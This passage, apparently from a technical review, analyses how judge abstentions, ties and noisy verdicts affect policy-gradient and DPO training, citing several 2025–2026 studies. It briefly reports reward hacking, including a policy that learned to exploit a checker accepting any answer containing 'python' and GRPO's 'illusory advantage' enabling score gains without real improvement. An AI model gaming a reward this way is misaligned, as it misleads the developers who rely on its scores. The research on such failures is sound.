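Leaving human ties out of the calibration pairs could push a judge's error rate well above its target. Suppose a judge meets a 10% error target on untied pairs with 50% coverage, and then receives 100 new pairs, of which 20 are human ties. It accepts 40 of the 80 untied pairs and gets 4 wrong. If it also accepts 10 of the ties, and picking any winner there counts as an error, 14 of its 50 verdicts are wrong, or 28%. If it accepts only 2 of the ties, 6 of its 42 verdicts are wrong, or about 14%, which still misses the target.

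If the calibration data includes ties and picking a winner on them counts as an error, the threshold becomes stricter and coverage falls. Jung and colleagues also tested their cascade on Auto-J, a dataset whose human labels include ties. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of its pairs, which the researchers think may be due to the tie label. The cascade met an 80% target in 90.2% of runs, but gave verdicts on only 42.6% of pairs.

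## What an abstention does to the policy gradient

When a judge withholds a verdict, the trainer still has to give every response in the group an advantage. Under the leave-one-out formula (RLOO), each pair of responses i and j adds this term to the update:

v_ij × [∇ log π(y_i | x) − ∇ log π(y_j | x)] / (K − 1),

where v_ij is +1 if response i wins and −1 if response j wins. A verdict thus makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with equal weight. The trainer has to choose what to put in place of v_ij when there is no verdict.

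### Six ways to treat an abstained pair

| Treatment | Size of the update | Direction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a zero margin | Smaller | Follows the decided pairs | Lower |
| Drop the pair and average over the rest | Back to full size | Favors responses that had easy opponents | Higher, since fewer verdicts carry the full weight |
| Drop the whole prompt | Zero for that prompt | Favors prompts that are easy to judge | Higher per batch, since fewer prompts remain |
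| Shrink the margin by confidence | Smaller on uncertain pairs | Keeps each pair's expected sign, favors clear pairs | Lower |
| Subtract an uncertainty penalty | Depends on how much uncertainty differs within the group | Favors responses the judge can score reliably | Depends on how well one can estimate the uncertainty |
| Escalate to a stronger judge | Full | Follows the stronger judge | Lower if that judge is more accurate |

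Recording an abstention as a zero margin can give quite different advantages from dropping the pair. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D. The judge abstains on A against C and on B against C, and decides the other four pairs correctly.

| Response | All pairs decided | Zero margin | Average over decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B | +1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1 |
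| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both treatments put C above B, because the judge abstained on two comparisons that C would have lost. With zero margins, C's advantage stays small. Averaging over the decided pairs gives C as large an advantage as A, because C won its only decided comparison, which was against the worst response. The averaged advantages also add up to +1 instead of zero, so the update pushes up the probability of the group as a whole, which adds noise. Averaging is reasonable when verdicts are missing for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as a failed call to the judge.

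Xu and colleagues shrink the margin and also escalate uncertain pairs. Their preference model divides its raw margin by a factor u, which starts at 1 and grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. A raw margin of 2 becomes 1.43 at u = 1.4. When u exceeds a threshold, which they set between 1.20 and 1.45 in most tests, DeepSeek-R1 decides the pair instead. They escalate based on u rather than a small margin because escalation helps only where the uncertainty is reducible. On RM-Bench, escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while escalating the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%.

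Pairs escalated to DeepSeek-R1 can dominate the update, although they are the ones the preference model was least certain about. If the trainer records a DeepSeek-R1 win as a 99% preference, the margin is 4.6, compared with 1 for a pair that the preference model puts at 73%. This weighting is appropriate only if DeepSeek-R1 is almost always right, which Xu and colleagues assume.

### How errors change the update

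Suppose a judge reverses each verdict with probability e, independently of what the responses contain. A pair with a true outcome of +1 then gets +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, for an average of 1 − 2e. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size at an error rate of 10%, and to 10% at 45%. Yu (2026) derives this result in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* and notes that the variance of each verdict does not shrink with the signal, because a wrong verdict has the same magnitude as a right one.

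A checker that passes or fails single responses has two error rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of such checkers, give the expected reward as

FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, FPR is the share of incorrect responses that pass, and FNR is the share of correct responses that fail. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant FPR. What remains is the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − FPR − FNR. A pairwise judge with the same error rate in both directions is the special case J = 1 − 2e.

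*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with noisy pass/fail rewards and finds that the proportion of incorrect answers falls to zero if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and grows until they dominate if J is negative. In this model, a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the amount of shrinkage. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that noise multiplies the mean-centred gradient by J and the GRPO gradient by

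J × (standard deviation of the clean rewards / standard deviation of the noisy rewards).

Suppose both error rates are 0.2, so J is 0.6. If half of the responses are correct, the clean and noisy rewards have the same standard deviation, and the GRPO gradient also shrinks to 0.6 times its clean value. If 90% are correct, the clean standard deviation is 0.30 and the noisy one is 0.44, so the gradient shrinks to 0.41 times its clean value. In this example, GRPO loses more signal on prompts that the policy usually answers correctly.

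Someone who knows the error rates can try to undo the shrinkage by replacing each reward r with (r − FPR) / J. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, this correction divides every advantage by J. At J = 0.3, that is equivalent to multiplying the reward's weight by 3.3 relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In El Mansouri and colleagues' test at that noise level, a small Qwen model reached 62.2% on grade-school mathematics without the correction, 68.3% with it and 74.3% with clean rewards.

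Under GRPO, the correction cancels because multiplying all rewards by a constant also multiplies their standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate the clean standard deviation and divide by that instead. With one real reward model, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%, while correcting only the rewards lowered it to 72.8%. Their theory implies that the rewards-only run should match the uncorrected one, yet they read the drop as support for the theory. The 3.7-point gap more likely reflects variation between single runs, and it is larger than the gain from the full correction.

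Experiments only partly support the prediction that random errors merely slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, although J is still 0.4 at that rate. Slower learning can also lower the final score if the training budget is fixed or if the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

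Errors that correlate with a feature of the response change the update's direction. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. One errs at random, so its expected update is 80% of the correct one. The other always prefers the worse response when that response displays a block of citations, and is otherwise right. Its errors reward citations, and the policy can learn to add them to every answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case from arithmetic training, in which a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time.

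Abstention helps against such errors only if the judge's confidence is low when it makes them. Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-5.5's preference for added citations, which suggests that a judge can be consistently biased.

Errors on close pairs do less harm to the gradient's direction. Yu shows that if errors become rarer as the gap between responses grows, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. In Yu's multi-step tasks, training collapsed when 25% of judgments were wrong independently, but was barely affected when the same share of errors was concentrated near ties. Abstaining on close pairs therefore mainly reduces variance.

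Position bias also leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged if the order of presentation is unrelated to the responses' content. Yu describes the expected update itself as unchanged, but it shrinks as position alone decides more of the verdicts, because those verdicts carry no information about quality. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) gives an example from training an image generator. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the first image won 62.5% of comparisons, and the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. Training on these rewards ended 3.84 points below training on verdicts from both orders. Extra noise in the advantages would explain the gap, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

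### When abstaining on hard pairs helps

Consider a judge that is 90% accurate on 80% of pairs and 55% accurate on the rest. Score each verdict +1 if it agrees with the truth, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if the judge abstains. A judge that always decides has a mean agreement of

0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.66.

If the judge abstains on the hard pairs, the mean is 0.64, so only 3% of the signal is lost. The standard deviation falls from 0.75 to 0.62, because the hard pairs no longer add full-size, nearly random terms to the gradient.

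The trainer can also keep every verdict and multiply each one by 2p − 1, where p is the judge's confidence in that verdict. This gives the easy pairs a weight of 0.8 and the hard pairs a weight of 0.1.

| Treatment | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean / standard deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Abstain on hard pairs | 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
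| Weight by 2p − 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

If the pairs are independent, the number needed for a given precision is proportional to (standard deviation / mean)². The judge that always decides therefore needs about 36% more pairs than the one that abstains. Weighting by 2p − 1 gives the highest ratio of mean to standard deviation of any weighting based on confidence alone. Its mean is smaller, but a larger learning rate can make up for that.

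The ratio describes verdicts, and steadier verdicts do not guarantee a steadier gradient. Pairs within a group share responses, so their errors are not independent. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives a counterexample from a related setting, where all responses in a group receive the same random grading errors instead of separate ones. Sharing the errors reduced the variance of reward differences by 9% but made the variance of the gradient 2.2 times as large. The gradient's variance also depends on how the rewards line up with the directions in which the responses move the policy.

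The last column of the table measures how far the number the trainer enters is from the truth. Let the true outcome be +1 or −1, and let p be the judge's calibrated confidence that the answer is +1. The expected squared errors are:

- Hard verdict (+1): zero if right and 4 if wrong, so 4(1 − p).
- Abstention (0): 1 in either case.
- Soft value (2p − 1): p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = 4p(1 − p).

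Abstention beats a hard verdict when 1 < 4(1 − p), or p < 0.75. This is Chow's rule with the penalty for abstaining set to one quarter of the penalty for an error. The soft value is never worse than either alternative, since 4p(1 − p) is at most 1 and at most 4(1 − p). At p = 0.75, for example, the hard verdict and abstention both have a loss of 1, and the soft value has a loss of 0.75.

The 0.75 threshold depends on the choice of squared error as the criterion. If the criterion is instead the ratio of mean to standard deviation, the example judge should abstain on its hard pairs only if its accuracy on them is below about 69%. Under both criteria, the judge should abstain if that accuracy is 55% and decide if it is 80%.

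If the soft value is never worse than abstaining, a judge with calibrated confidence has no statistical reason to abstain. The case for a hard cut-off depends on the confidence values being wrong. Suppose the judge reports 70% confidence on pairs where it is guessing. The soft value is 0.4, and its expected squared error is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16, compared with 1 for abstaining. In general, a soft value beats abstention if it has the right sign and is less than twice the correct value. A reported 70% is therefore worth using only if the verdicts are right more than 60% of the time. The trainer can use labelled comparisons to find where confidence stops being informative, then enter zero below that point and soft values above it.

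A hard cut is also sensible when the judge's confidence isn't graded. After a chain of thought, many judges put almost all their probability on one verdict, so weighting by 2p − 1 changes almost nothing. The only available sign of uncertainty is then a disagreement between the two presentation orders, and entering zero when they disagree makes use of it.

Hard filtering can also discard useful information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy learned mathematics from the majority answer among its own samples, with a tool-based verifier checking the votes. Between 25% and 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct. Giving verified votes extra weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding unverified votes made results worse.

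### How group normalisation magnifies a single verdict

Suppose the judge decides only one of the six pairs in a group of four responses, preferring A to D, and the trainer scores the other five as ties. The win shares are 2/3 for A, 1/2 for B and C, and 1/3 for D. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is only 0.118, so it magnifies the small differences.

| Response | GRPO, all pairs decided | GRPO, one pair decided | RLOO, all pairs decided | RLOO, one pair decided |
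|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | +1.41 | +1 | +1/3 |
| B | +0.45 | 0 | +1/3 | 0 |
| C | −0.45 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1 | −1/3 |

GRPO gives response A a larger advantage for one win and five abstentions than for three wins. If that single verdict is wrong, GRPO pushes the policy just as hard in the wrong direction. RLOO reduces the push to a third if the trainer scores undecided pairs as zero. Averaging over only the decided pairs would return the scores of A and D to +1 and −1.

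This happens because GRPO weights groups equally. Whenever the rewards in a group are unequal, the squared advantages add up to K. An abstention can therefore shift weight between responses, but it cannot reduce the group's influence unless the judge abstains on every pair. Equal confidence weights also cancel out, as they did for the judge that gave every winner 51%.

Grading errors produce the same pattern. Sakib calculates that if all eight responses in a group are correct but the grader wrongly fails one, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. With an error rate of 5%, a third of all-correct groups would contain such a false contrast. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a response whose reward is one grid step above seven equal rewards gets +2.47, however small the step. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, calls this an "illusory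 advantage" and blames it for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better. It instead rewards images for winning pairwise comparisons, which spreads the rewards out, but this works only if the judge decides most pairs.

A more direct remedy is to skip dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. When the responses are close in quality, most of the standard deviation comes from noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as a real difference in quality would be. Removing the division raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference in mathematics with exact pass/fail rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports faster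 improvement on open-ended tasks after replacing the division with a fixed multiplier.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* discusses dividing by a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch instead of over each group. Each group's total squared advantage is then proportional to the variance of its rewards. The group with one decided pair would count a tenth as much as a fully decided group, while under GRPO both count the same.

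The rescaling also affects methods that neutralise individual responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on scores from two judges. When the judges disagreed strongly about a response, they replaced its reward with the mean of the remaining rewards, which sets its advantage to zero. GRPO then enlarges the other advantages. If four of eight rewards are replaced, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.41 and the other four advantages rise by the same factor.

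In their medical training, neutralising 5% of responses raised the score on a health benchmark from 0.314, with no filtering, to 0.330, while neutralising 14% lowered it to 0.251. The researchers attribute the drop to too little remaining signal. But neutralising only 2% also lowered the score, to 0.273, so some of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs. On science questions, neutralising 24% gave the best validation score. These results support filtering some disagreements but do not show how much filtering is safe in general.

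### Prompts that stop contributing

Abstentions are rarely spread evenly over prompts. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a batch concern everyday advice and 20% concern mathematical proofs, and the judge decides 90% of the advice pairs but only 20% of the proof pairs. Proofs then make up 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%, of the decided pairs. With zero margins and RLOO, the policy learns about proofs a fifth as fast as it would if the judge decided every pair with the same accuracy. If the trainer drops every prompt with fewer than half its pairs decided, the policy may learn nothing about proofs.

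How much the policy loses from an abstention depends on why the judge abstained. It loses little if the responses are equally good, but if one proof is valid and the judge cannot tell which, it loses the feedback it needs to improve. Judges may well be least reliable where the policy has most to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier working without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

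A related bias arises with pass/fail rewards when a trainer keeps only groups that contain both passes and failures. With two responses per prompt, every such group has one of each and a mean reward of 0.5, so the correct response always gets an advantage of 0.5. Its true advantage over the policy's average is 0.9 on a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.1 on a prompt with a 90% success rate. The estimated advantage is therefore too low for a rare success on a hard prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

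Filtering out groups with equal rewards mostly saves computation, because those groups produce no update. But dropping a prompt because the judge was often unsure also discards verdicts that would have changed the policy.

Giving the decided proof pairs five times the weight could compensate, but it also multiplies their errors by five and assumes that they resemble the undecided pairs. Reweighting cannot help with prompts on which the judge never decides. The trainer needs a better judge for those, and could use it mainly on pairs from topics with low coverage. Reporting coverage by topic during training would at least show where the training signal is being lost.

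### Pessimism as an alternative

An abstention treats an uncertain response as neither good nor bad. Pessimism lowers its reward instead. The idea comes from attempts to stop a policy from drifting toward unusual responses that a reward model overrates. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution of possible scores r and derive the pessimistic reward

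−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model. In their derivation, the same number also limits how far an imagined adversary can shift the distribution toward low scores. A large β gives the average score, and a β near zero gives the lowest possible score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

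μ − σ² / (2β).

Earlier methods combine the scores of several reward models by taking their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of the variance. These methods are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2, and the pessimistic reward with β = 1 is −0.46. If all ten models give a plainer response 0.5, averaging ranks the disputed response higher, while pessimism ranks the plainer one higher. A judge that abstains because of the disagreement ranks neither above the other.

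Pessimism is the better choice if the two dissenting models have noticed a real problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues warn that filtering out disagreements could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety risk that the other misses. Abstaining discards that flag, while a pessimistic reward counts it against the response. But pessimism also discourages good responses that are merely unfamiliar, such as a correct proof by an unusual method.

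The penalty affects a policy update only if uncertainty differs between responses in the group. If every response has the same variance, subtracting the baseline removes the penalty, and the update still follows the uncertain scores. Abstention works in that case because it acts on the uncertain comparison itself. The penalty is also awkward to apply to a judge that only compares pairs, because the uncertainty belongs to the pair and does not show which response to penalise.

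An abstention threshold only needs uncertainty estimates to be in the right order, but a penalty also needs them to be the right size. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The normal approximation can also be badly wrong when β is small. For the disputed response at β = 0.25, the full formula gives −1.60, while the approximation gives −3.92, far below the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation but no training experiment. They recommend training reward models with the Brier score or with labels that record the strength of a preference, so that the variance reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty.

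## Abstention in preference datasets

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of response pairs that people or a judge have already compared. The policy generates no responses during this training, so there is no group of samples from which to calculate an advantage. The loss function takes each pair and its label, so developers have to decide what a pair without a reliable label should contribute to the loss.

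### How DPO uses a label

Rafailov and colleagues introduced the most widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it calculates scores from the policy itself. A response's score depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The margin of a labelled pair is

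d = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))],

where β sets the scale. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, −log sigmoid(d), and each training step moves the parameters in proportion to

β × sigmoid(−d) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so d is zero and sigmoid(−d) is 0.5 for every pair. A label chosen by coin flip therefore gives the same initial push as one on which all annotators agreed. The push shrinks as d grows but never reaches zero, so the loss on a single label has no minimum. With β = 0.1, even a margin of d = 1, which corresponds to a preference of only 73%, requires the policy to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

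As in reward-model training, conflicting labels for the same pair would limit d, but most pairs have only one label, and a second pass through the data repeats that label.

### Four treatments of an uncertain pair

The trainer can delete the pair, soften its label, record a tie or reverse the label. The table gives the loss for each treatment and the push toward the labelled winner, without the factor β. A negative push favors the other response.

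| Treatment | Loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win | −log sigmoid(d) | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Delete | none | 0 | 0 |
| Soften to 60/40 | −0.6 log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−d) | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| Tie, Davidson (ν = 1) | −log P(tie) | 0 | −0.23 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper (a = 1.1) | −log P(tie) | 0 | −0.67 |
| Reverse | −log sigmoid(−d) | −0.50 | −0.88 |

Softening the label gives the loss a minimum, which is at d = 0.41 for a 60/40 label. For a 50/50 label, the minimum is at d = 0, as it is for a tie, and the gradient is the same as for a Davidson tie when ν is close to zero.

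Deleting a pair and labeling it 50/50 have different effects, although both seem neutral. In the policy gradient of the previous section, a zero margin adds nothing to the update. In DPO, a 50/50 label adds nothing only while d is zero. If training on other pairs moves d away from zero, the label pulls it back.

A 50/50 label pulls the policy towards preferring neither response, which is useful if the two are equally good. It is harmful if one of two proofs is valid and the judge could not tell which, because other pairs may teach the policy to recognise valid proofs and the label would counteract that training. Deleting such a pair is safer. A soft label or a tie suits a pair on which people disagree or in which neither response is better.

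### Training on ties as ties

Chen and colleagues tested the Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie models in DPO. They replaced the Bradley-Terry probability with each model's probability of a win or a tie, and set the constants so that equal responses tie half the time.

For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a policy with ordinary DPO on all the pairs. They then labelled the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie, so about 15% of the pairs were ties.

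The table gives each method's best score across the tested values of β. The number in brackets is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's. Where several runs tie for the best score, the table gives the lowest KL divergence among them. The summarization scores are win rates against 256 human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model.

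| Training | Chinese–English | French–English | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 (0) | 74.8 (0) | 37.5% (0) |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added as ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, ties added as ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

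(The table leaves out one Chinese–English run that scored 67.7 by producing translations three times too long.)

Adding the tied pairs as wins lowered the best score on all three tasks, though barely on French–English. With the tie models, the policy matched the best Chinese–English score at less than half the divergence. On French–English, ordinary DPO on clear pairs did about as well as the tie models at similar divergence.

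On summaries, the two tie models did better than ordinary DPO on clear pairs when the policy stayed close to the reference. Both had win rates of about 68% at a divergence near 12.5, while ordinary DPO had 63.7% at 10.0 and 62.5% at 26.8. With 256 summaries, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the results suggest this advantage but don't firmly establish it.

As a control, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair. Ordinary DPO then scored 60.9%, compared with 58.6% with the original labels. The original labels apparently carried no useful information about which summary was better, and this supports the choice of these pairs as ties.

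Deleting ties also left the policy with strong preferences between equally good translations. On new pairs with nearly equal BLEURT scores, the policy trained only on clear pairs had margins with a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1, so it often gave one translation a near-certain probability of winning. Training with the Rao-Kupper model reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

The tie loss itself may not have produced the better scores, because the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models also change the loss on clear pairs. At a reward margin of d = 2, ordinary DPO pushes a clear pair apart with a weight of 0.12, Davidson with 0.27 and Rao-Kupper with 0.29. The study did not train either tie model on clear pairs alone, or ordinary DPO with 50/50 labels on the ties. Those two controls would separate the effect of the ties from the effect of the stronger push on clear pairs.

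### Reversing labels that look wrong

A mislabelled pair still contains useful information if the trainer can detect the mistake. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, train on a mixture of three losses for each pair:

- clean: −log sigmoid(d), the ordinary DPO loss
- flip: −log sigmoid(−d), which reverses the label
- tie: log(1 + e^|d|), which pushes against whichever response the policy currently favors

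The weights of the three losses depend on the policy's own margin, d. The method standardises d by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, giving z. The clean weight grows with z, the flip weight grows as z becomes more negative, and the tie weight is proportional to a factor that is largest at z = 0. If one weight clearly dominates, the mixture of the three losses replaces much of the ordinary DPO loss; otherwise the pair keeps most of its ordinary loss. The method therefore defers its correction on low-confidence pairs but still trains on their labels, whereas abstaining would withhold those labels from training.

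Adding the weighted clean and flip losses is equivalent to training on a soft label with a loss weight that varies from pair to pair. For example, a clean weight of 0.6 and a flip weight of 0.2 give the same gradient as a 75/25 label with its loss multiplied by 0.8.

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the average win rate against ordinary DPO across four benchmarks, as judged by a reward model.

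| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97% |
| No tie loss | 57.56% |
| No running calibration of the margin | 57.52% |
| Uncertain pairs down-weighted, no correction | 53.42% |
| No reversal | 51.62% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.93% |

Removing the reversal lowered performance by 7.4 points, while removing the tie loss lowered it by only 1.4. The 1.4-point drop could easily be chance, because in a separate test with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the method's win rate was between 1.5 and 7 points on individual benchmarks. The researchers also chose the four benchmarks because they showed the clearest differences between versions, so the gaps may be smaller on other benchmarks.

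The tie loss had little opportunity to help because its weight was always small. On a separate dataset with several human judgements per pair, its average weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them chose a tie. The weight was correctly higher for ties, but even then the tie loss made up only about a tenth of the total.

The method nevertheless handled artificial ties well. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. In a related test, a policy trained on the original data gave these artificial ties an average flip weight of 0.194, compared with 0.127 for other pairs, and an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084. The method thus responded to ties mostly by softening their labels. The experiment did not include a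 run with the artificial ties deleted, so it does not show that keeping them was better than deleting them.

Using the policy's margin to detect wrong labels can also favor reversing a label that the policy agrees with, because z measures the distance from the average margin. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, the average flip weight was 0.473 for the reversed pairs and 0.197 for the rest. Some unchanged labels may also have been wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of labels from the original dataset. A calibrated judge could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the policy has already learned, but the study did not test this.

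### A small gap and an unreliable label

Developers commonly filter preference data by the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. A small gap means the reward model has low confidence, but the label may still be reliable if it comes from another source. Two programs can differ by one character and receive almost the same score, yet a test can show that only one of them works. Conversely, a reward model biased toward citations can score the worse response much higher.

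In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the size of the reward gap between paired responses. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked responses at seven points of the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points.

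For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%. Pairing the maximum with the minimum, which gives the widest gap, scored about three points below the best pair. It also gave the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting.

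These results support choosing pairs with a wide gap when many responses are available. They do not show that narrow-gap labels are wrong, because the same reward model labelled every pair. In the weak combination, the rejected response scored higher than about 84% of the policy's usual responses, assuming normally distributed scores. The low win rate may therefore come partly from training the policy away from good responses.

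*When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, tested a filter based on which response scores higher instead of the size of the gap. In four of five public preference datasets, an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the disagreements probably come from mislabelled pairs and others from pairs that are hard to separate. One of the four datasets, HelpSteer, consists mostly of pairs with similar scores.

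The fifth dataset shows why the size and direction of a reward gap need separate checks. It contains pairs of programs, and some pairs have small gaps because the two programs do the same thing but differ in their comments. Even so, the reward model agreed with this dataset's labels more often than with those of the other four.

### Does deletion discard useful pairs?

The usual objection to filtering is that it removes hard comparisons a policy could still learn from. Rao and Kupper made a similar point about ties in 1967. Developers often filter anyway. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses, and that Qwen2's developers kept only the most and least preferred responses to each prompt.

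Djuhera and colleagues first built a filtered mixture of 170,000 pairs from the five datasets. They kept a pair only if the reward model agreed with its label, the prompt was well written, and the chosen response had a high enough score. The mixture was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and gave slightly higher average scores. However, with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 80.35% to 79.38% on an instruction-following test and from 67.24% to 65.61% on a programming test.

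The researchers then restored 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The two scores rose to 81.13% and 69.05%, both higher than with TuluDPO, so the initial filtering had removed useful pairs. The labels of the 17,000 restored pairs still had to match the reward model's preference, so the loss came from the other filters. The result is therefore no reason to keep pairs whose labels look wrong.

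Cho and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison between reversing suspect labels and filtering them out, because they include ROPO, an earlier method that combines repeated filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels. The table gives average win rates for a seven-billion-parameter policy on three benchmarks, measured against DPO trained on the same data.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
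|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | none | 50.0% | 25.9% |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar | 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| ORPO-mix | none | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 69.5% | 68.7% |

When many labels were wrong, filtering did almost as well as reversing them, so discarding the information in those pairs did little harm. The objection is stronger for clean data. On the unaltered Nectar dataset, ROPO performed far worse than ordinary DPO, although its different loss may explain part of the drop. On the unaltered ORPO-mix dataset, ROPO did not hurt performance.

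Reducing the influence of uncertain pairs is not clearly better than filtering them out. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair but varies a target γ in the loss −log sigmoid(d − γ). Pairs with a small margin get a lower target, which reduces their gradient. Because the method uses the policy's own margin, it also reduces the gradient for hard pairs with correct labels.

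Sun and colleagues compared variable targets with softening and filtering on Mistral-7B, using SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. With 20% of labels reversed, the average benchmark score was 23.1 without treatment, 24.1 with softened labels, 24.4 with a method that filters ambiguous pairs, and 24.7 with variable targets. Individual scores in the study's main AlpacaEval 2 results have standard errors above one point, so the differences between the three treatments are too small to rank them.

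Softening every label by the same amount can make training worse. In Cho and colleagues' main comparison, uniform softening did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. A calibrated judge would avoid this by softening each label according to that label's probability, which leaves clear pairs almost unchanged.

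## Experiments with uncertain comparisons in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step, so training must handle any uncertain comparisons before the next update. Researchers have sent such comparisons to a stronger judge, scored them as ties, removed them, or reduced their weight. Most of these experiments also changed something else, and few repeated each training run often enough to rule out chance.

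### Escalating uncertain pairs

Xu and colleagues tested escalation during training. Their preference model judges most pairs itself and sends the least familiar ones to DeepSeek-R1. The preference model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a new final layer. It takes the prompt and both responses as a single input, and its internal state at the last token is a vector h that summarises the comparison. Xu and colleagues computed the margin from h with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions become less certain as an input gets further from the training data. An ordinary preference model would use a weighted sum of the entries of h.

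The layer first passes h through a large set of random cosine functions,

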